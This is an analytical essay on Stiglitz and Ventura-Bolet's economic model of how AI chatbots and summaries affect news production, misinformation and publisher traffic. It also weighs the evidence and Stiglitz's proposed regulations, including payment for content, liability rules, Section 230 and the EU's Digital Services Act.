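So far γ has stayed fixed, which leaves out the main benefit of AI, better transmission of information. Better transmission makes reporting cheaper, but it also makes a scoop less valuable because everybody hears it sooner. The stock of information, Q, can therefore fall, as in the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox. People may still be better informed, since each can draw on a larger share of what remains. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet measure what a typical person can draw on as γQ. When γ rises, γQ jumps at once and people welcome the new technology. γQ then declines as the stock shrinks, possibly below its starting level.

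In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, the economist Wei Li (2025) asked for a threshold for when the gain from better transmission (γ) outweighs the loss from λ. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's paper doesn't give one, but one follows from the special case it uses to illustrate γ, in which value and cost depend only on γQ. With the numbers above, people end up better informed if γ(1−λ) rises and worse informed if it falls. If λ goes from 0.2 to 0.4, γ has to rise by a third to compensate.

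In this special case, better transmission on its own always leaves people better informed in the end. Raising γ from 1 to 1.4 lowers the stock from 6.18 to about 5.2, but what each person can draw on rises from 6.18 to about 7.3. A higher γ alone could do lasting harm only if it discouraged reporting in some further way. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends mainly on lost visits and the low cost of producing lies.

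### Why more accurate AI could be worse

Chatbots' mistakes currently protect newspapers. A resident who doesn't quite trust what a chatbot told her about lead opens the newspaper's story to check, and the newspaper earns something from her visit. As chatbots become more accurate, fewer people will check, so λ rises. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet conclude that AI can cause a collapse without being extremely advanced, if it summarises reporting well but can't do the reporting itself. In the July 2026 article they say this is the present situation, because people are still better at investigative research, but they concede that the advantage may narrow. If AI could eventually do the reporting too, losing reporters' work would matter much less.

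Stiglitz's "garbage in, garbage out" warning, which he gave Gioino in March 2026, is nearly the opposite worry, that AI is not good enough. He argues that AI cannot separate knowledge from noise, so it turns bad material into polished bad answers. The first problem can lead to the second if accurate chatbots draw readers away, newspapers cut back, and the next chatbots have worse material to learn from. But if chatbots' answers became noticeably worse, readers would have a reason to go back to newspapers, and the decline would slow. The warning therefore holds only if readers mistake polish for quality, as Stiglitz says they will.

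His vaccine example, in which AI cannot recognise that one good study outweighs many bad articles, is wrong about current models. The leading ones answer that vaccines work, whereas they would answer the opposite if, as he suggests, they repeated the view of whoever writes most. Even the older model that Costello and colleagues used in their 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories was accurate on subjects where believers write a great deal. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims from the model as true.

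A model also should not rely on a single article, even one from a leading medical journal. Much of the modern fear of vaccines began with Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study of twelve children in *The Lancet*, which the journal retracted in 2010.

### What the model leaves out

Li's most basic complaint is that without calibrated simulations, readers can't tell how large the effects might be or which matter most. Li also objects to treating the share of discerning readers as fixed, because people decide whether to check a story, and AI changes both how much effort checking takes and how reliable it is. If lies became common, more people might find checking worthwhile, which would limit the damage. Li would also replace the strict division between truth and lies with a scale of quality, and would let liars target the people most likely to believe them.

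Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that they leave out subscriptions, which some newspapers now depend on more than advertising. They also acknowledge that they treat AI as an external shock, although AI companies choose how much attention to take. They suggest that a monopolist might hold back because it would need newspapers to keep producing material. Competing companies, however, might each take as much as they could and cause a collapse that none of them wanted.

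The model's most important omission is reputation, since its producers lose nothing later by lying today. In the earlier water example, the investigation cost $300,000 and the blogger's false story $500, which makes θ less than 0.002. At that value, the formula implies that practically all news is false. Yet making up a story was almost free long before AI, and newspapers did not mostly print inventions. Presumably the cost of being caught, in lost readers and libel suits, deterred them. That cost can count as part of θ, but AI does not obviously reduce it for a newspaper that publishes under its own name. It matters much less to an anonymous website, which can reappear under a new name.

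In support, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) had newspaper readers try to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The exercise made readers more worried about AI fakes and less trusting of news in general, but increased their demand for the sources they trusted most. If that result holds more widely, easily produced falsehoods make a good reputation more valuable, which offsets some of the damage in the model.

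### Whether AI is taking readers from the news

The best evidence on λ is about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Agarwal (2026) reported a field experiment in which he and a colleague randomly removed these summaries for some users. As they explain in ProMarket, over 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026, and the researchers followed them for two weeks. When a summary appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent but did not change clicks on sponsored links. Websites therefore lost visitors while Google's advertisers did not, which is very close to what Stiglitz means by theft.

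Google replies that its summaries contain links, which send readers to useful pages, but few people seem to follow them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, users clicked on a cited source in 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary.

The effect on a whole website can be much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced the summaries. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5 per cent relative to the other versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and only some searches there produced a summary, so the effect on an exposed reader was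 probably larger. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also note that older news aggregators mostly helped publishers. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell.

News sites have lost far more search traffic than Wikipedia did in that study. According to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, visits from Google search to over 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent in the year to November 2025. By September 2026, Southern's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (2026) was reporting an annual fall of 40 per cent. But λ has not risen nearly as much, because search supplies only some of a newspaper's readers. In Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated*, total page views fell by only 6 per cent, as readers arrived by other routes. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by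 search traffic declines* (2026) attributed that fall to ordinary causes, such as a year without a big election.

More recent figures look worse. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, reported that visits to top American news sites fell 30 per cent, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, though the first figure is from the month of a presidential election. AI summaries can't explain all of the longer-term decline. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that before Google introduced the summaries in May 2024, publishers were already losing visitors who came to their sites directly, while search traffic held steady.

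The model's central prediction is about reporting rather than visits, and there is less evidence for it. UCLA Anderson Review gives the example of Business Insider, which cut 21 per cent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, though most of that period came before AI summaries. Chartbeat found that small publishers lost 60 per cent of their search traffic and large ones 22 per cent. This pattern is more worrying given Stiglitz's argument about local news, because a small local paper is often the only one that would test a city's water.

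### Whether AI helps readers detect lies

The Costello experiment, in which a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories, is the best evidence that AI could raise ω instead of lowering it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet object that people don't verify everything they read. Ventura-Bolet told Ethosfera that verifying will always be harder than misinforming unless everyone has an unbiased personal agent that reads along with them. The people in the experiment had agreed to discuss their beliefs, which is very different from checking a story that turns up in a feed.

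If such an agent became common, it could do a lot of good, according to the model. With θ at 0.3, raising the share of discerning readers from six in ten to seven in ten would cut lies from 59 per cent of new information to none. But readers who rely on an agent to check the newspaper may soon let it read the newspaper for them, which would also raise λ.

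## The regulation Stiglitz proposes, and the case against it

An AI agent that checks every story for its owner would be a remedy for misinformation that needs no new law. Defenders of laissez-faire offer four remedies of this kind: competition will reward quality, readers can learn to spot lies, detection technology will catch up, and platforms will police themselves. Stiglitz rejects all four, though his reasons are stronger for some than for others.

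### Whether the market can correct itself

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that successful policies on misinformation have to work with market forces instead of against them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet reply that competition between news producers does not necessarily benefit society. Their model has as much competition as possible, with countless small producers, and lies still appear when too few readers can detect them. But the model leaves out reputation, which is the main way competition rewards honesty, so it cannot settle the question. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because making AI companies pay for news would create a market where there is hardly one now.

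Teaching readers to spot lies can help. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues found that a short list of tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5 per cent, though similar training had no effect in a rural part of India. Stiglitz told Ethosfera that deepfakes can deceive even well-trained people. In his model, the share of readers who must be discerning to keep lies out rises as lies become cheaper to produce. If a lie costs a tenth as much as the truth, that share is more than nine in ten. Checking also takes time. If each of the city's 500,000 residents spent ten minutes checking the blogger's $500 story about the lead tests, they would spend over 83,000 hours in total.

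Stiglitz says the makers of deepfakes are currently ahead of detection technology. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show whether a story was true, since people can write lies without AI and honest reporters use it.

He is most convincing when he argues against relying on platforms to police themselves. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Two months later, in *AI, The Information Ecosystem, and the Economy*, the slides for a lecture at Peking University, Stiglitz (2025) listed "end of content moderation" among the signs that technology companies had lost any sense of social responsibility. He told Ethosfera he had heard that about 10 per cent of Meta's revenue was associated with scams. That matches internal documents reported by Reuters in November 2025, in which Meta projected that scams and banned goods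 would bring in about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and it charged likely scammers higher rates.

Stiglitz also wants advertisers to avoid irresponsible media. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry group, tried to set common standards for this but closed in August 2024, days after X sued it over an alleged boycott.

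### What he would change

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet developed their argument for policymakers in "Information in the Age of AI: Challenges and Solutions", an essay in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). Stiglitz has since called for a "progressive AI agenda" for the economy as a whole, the subject of his Financial Times essay of 12 September 2026. He took it up again at a conference in India that November, as a way to balance winners and losers, according to Hindustan Times' *Progressive AI agenda required for a balance between winners, losers* (2026). His main proposals on information, from these and other works, are:

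| Proposal | How it changes incentives |
|---|---|
| Payment for content | A newspaper earns something even when a chatbot's user never visits it |
| Public support for media, financed by digital taxes | Reporters can do work that loses money |
| Liability for making or spreading disinformation | Lying costs more |
| Compulsory removal of fraudulent content | A scam has less time to make money |
| Algorithmic transparency | Platforms can no longer promote harmful content unobserved |
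| Limits on virality | A lie reaches fewer people before anyone can answer it |
| Competition law | Large platforms have less power to dictate terms |

Suppose chatbots took 60 per cent of readers' attention, which is enough for truthful news to collapse in the earlier calibration. If AI companies paid news producers a sixth of what the lost visits would have earned, producers would have the same income as if chatbots had taken 50 per cent, and truthful news could just survive. But payment would not change the proportion of lies, because the blogger also gets paid when a chatbot uses his story. Liability would change it by making lying more expensive relative to reporting. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet therefore say that policy has to both support news producers' income and discourage lying.

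### Making AI companies pay for news

Stiglitz told Ethosfera that companies should pay for what they take from the media because it is intellectual property. Copyright law only partly supports this, because it protects the wording of the newspaper's story about lead but not the fact that the water company faked its tests, which a chatbot can report in its own words.

AI companies in the United States also rely on "fair use", a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025 two federal judges accepted this defence for training AI on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. One judge, Vince Chhabria, said he ruled for Meta because the writers suing the company had not produced evidence that its AI would damage the market for their work. Similarly, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet want the law to take into account whether the copying improves or worsens the information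 ecosystem. In the Peking slides Stiglitz concedes that badly designed intellectual property law could stifle innovation.

A small newspaper with a clear right to payment would still be in a weak position against Google. Ventura-Bolet raised this problem in the Ethosfera interview, and Stiglitz pointed to Australia, which requires bargaining in good faith. Under Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, if a publisher and a platform can't agree, each names a price and an arbitrator chooses one of the two. Suppose the arbitrator thinks $4 million is fair. If Google offers $1 million and the newspaper asks for $10 million, Google's offer is closer and wins. The newspaper would have won if it had asked for $6 million, so both sides have reason to be moderate.

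The code applied only to platforms that the government designated, and in its first years the government designated none. The threat of designation was enough to produce more than 30 deals, worth about A$200 million a year by common estimates. Facebook had first blocked news in Australia for about a week. The Taipei Times (2021) argued that such tactics could not last, because platforms that denied their users information would become less attractive.

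Canada's experience counts against that prediction. Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023, and in August Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on the two platforms. About 30 per cent of local outlets had stopped posting on social media, and only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the ban. Canadians were using Facebook about as much as before, according to market data reported by Reuters. The ban was still in place in August 2025.

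Google stayed in Canada and agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The difference suggests that payment laws work on companies that need news. A chatbot needs recent reporting to answer questions about this week's events, while a social network can fill its feed with family photographs. Stiglitz's proposal may work better on AI companies than on the social media companies it first targeted.

Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. That December the Australian government proposed charging large platforms whether or not they carried news, and reducing the charge for those that paid publishers. This design is better than the original because a platform can't escape the charge by blocking news.

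Critics object that payment rules favour large publishers, and the Australian record supports them. Facebook refused to make deals with SBS, a public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp made deals with both Google and Facebook. In 2024 it also signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI that could be worth more than $250 million, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Stiglitz's proposal would send money to the owner he most often blames for the state of the media. Canada divides Google's money according to how many journalists each publisher employs, which is fairer to small newspapers but also doesn't take the quality of their work into account.

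More revenue for publishers may not lead to more reporting, either. The Australian code did not require publishers to spend the money on reporters. *Digital platforms and the future of news*, an academic article on the Australian and Canadian rules, examines whether such measures can sustain public interest journalism.

France offers better evidence for good-faith bargaining. Its competition authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to negotiate properly with publishers. In 2024 it fined the company another €250 million for breaking commitments made after the first fine. Among other breaches, Google had used publishers' content to train its chatbot without telling them.

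### Public money and political control

In 2025 eleven economists, including Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and Philippe Aghion, signed an open letter on the news industry's financial crisis, published in Twentytwo13's *Global information crisis poses dire threat to economic prosperity, human progress*. They ask governments to invest in independent media and adopt an "information industrial policy" that rewards facts over lies. They say Russia spends at least three times as much on propaganda and disinformation as the largest democracies give in foreign aid to free media. They also call for strong safeguards against government capture and suggest sending money through pooled bodies such as the International Fund for Public Interest Media. The signatories do not mention liability or compulsory removal, so the letter is not evidence that the other ten support those parts of Stiglitz's programme.

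Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet would fund public support with digital taxes. A 3 per cent tax on $1 billion of platform revenue would raise $30 million, enough for a hundred investigations like the one into the city's water. Canada had such a tax but withdrew it in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

Political control is a danger wherever governments advertise in newspapers, as they do in Spain. Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli found that Argentine newspapers gave corruption scandals less front-page space in months when they received more government advertising. Since August 2025 EU law has required public bodies to distribute advertising by open and objective criteria, which should help in Spain if the authorities enforce it.

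The direct support that Stiglitz prefers would also go to independent media "that prove their quality". But somebody would have to judge that quality, and politicians can withdraw direct support. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting supported American public radio and television, and Congress used to approve its money two years in advance to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation announced that it would close. Sweden and Britain, which Stiglitz cites as successes, have been less hostile to public media. His safeguards may therefore depend on a political consensus that is missing where he thinks they are most needed.

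### Who should pay for a lie

When six readers in ten are discerning, the model implies that lying pays unless it costs at least 40 per cent as much as reporting. In the water example that threshold is $120,000, but the blogger spent only $500. If courts caught one such lie in four, the penalty would have to be $478,000 to make lying unprofitable. Few bloggers could pay that, and an anonymous one might never be found, so Stiglitz has a good reason to hold platforms responsible as well.

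In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law mostly prevents this by not treating websites as the publishers of what their users post. Stiglitz wants to restore the accountability that it removed and hold AI companies to the same standard. But the earlier rules discouraged moderation. In 1995 a New York court held that an online service called Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that never looked at its users' posts was safer. Congress passed Section 230 largely to remove this incentive not to moderate, so simply repealing the section could bring it back.

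Platforms that fear liability may also delete too much. A platform earns a fraction of a cent from a typical post but could lose millions in a lawsuit, so it has little reason to defend a post that is probably true. When Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 for content that promoted prostitution, Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including ads from people who only wanted a date. Stiglitz's general reply to critics of regulation, that the law has always limited some speech, doesn't address this problem. Limiting liability to paid ads, or to posts that a platform's own software has promoted, would do more to address it.

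Stiglitz defends liability for promoted posts by arguing that "algorithmic editing is still editing". An American appeals court reasoned similarly in 2024, when it held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. But if ranking posts is editing, platforms also have some of an editor's free-speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment can cover a platform's choices about what to show.

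The First Amendment also limits what liability could achieve. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. The laboratory could sue the blogger for claiming that it mixed up the water samples, because he damaged its reputation, but there would be no obvious plaintiff if he wrote that lead is good for children. Liability would therefore reach frauds and personal smears more easily than falsehoods about vaccines or elections, which worry Stiglitz most.

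On AI, Stiglitz argues that "algorithmic defamation is still defamation". ChatGPT gave a journalist a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against him, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. If warnings are enough to avoid liability, AI companies will have little legal reason to prevent such errors.

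Stiglitz admits that people abuse libel laws, and they could abuse a liability law too. A newspaper is much easier to sue than an anonymous blogger, so the water company could use the law against the true story. In 2024 Trump sued CBS under a Texas law against deceptive trade practices, over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. CBS said the suit had no merit, but its owner, Paramount, needed government approval for a merger and paid $16 million to settle in July 2025. If such suits raise the cost of reporting by a larger proportion than the cost of lying, liability will increase the share of lies instead of reducing it as intended.

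### Europe's rules and the American response

The European Union has gone furthest towards adopting the other measures. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content. They must also explain removals and let users appeal, which partly addresses the worry about over-removal. The largest platforms must assess risks to elections, give researchers access to data and explain how they rank posts. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide revenue. The act does not ban falsehoods that are otherwise legal, so critics overstate its resemblance to a ministry of truth.

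Stiglitz calls the act a framework that will almost surely need strengthening. He would add limits on virality. WhatsApp introduced one such limit in April 2020, when it let people forward an already widely forwarded message to only one chat at a time. The number of such forwards fell by 70 per cent, though nobody knows how many of the forwards it prevented were of true messages.

He also thinks the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, is a step in the right direction but probably too weak. Competition law could help news most by letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from its search results. The European Commission opened an investigation into this problem in December 2025. But more competition between AI companies might cause the collapse the model describes.

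Evidence that these laws have reduced falsehood is still thin, and enforcement has been slow. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, more than two years after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms. It fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, poor transparency about advertisements and restrictions on researchers. The fine did not concern whether any post was true. Later that month the United States accused Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the act, of censorship and barred him from entering the country.

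Stiglitz anticipated that accusation in the Peking slides, replying that people should be even more uncomfortable when a private company with market power decides what they see. His reply is a good argument for transparency and competition, but a weaker one for giving officials power over content.

Stiglitz told Ethosfera that he had more hope for countries where democracy was stronger than in the United States. Australia is one of them. A survey by the Australian National University, reported by Open Forum, found that people there rated disinformation as more serious than the prospect of a foreign military attack. Even so, in November 2024 the government withdrew a bill that would have let regulators fine platforms up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for failing to control misinformation. Opponents had called the bill censorship, and it had no majority in the Senate.
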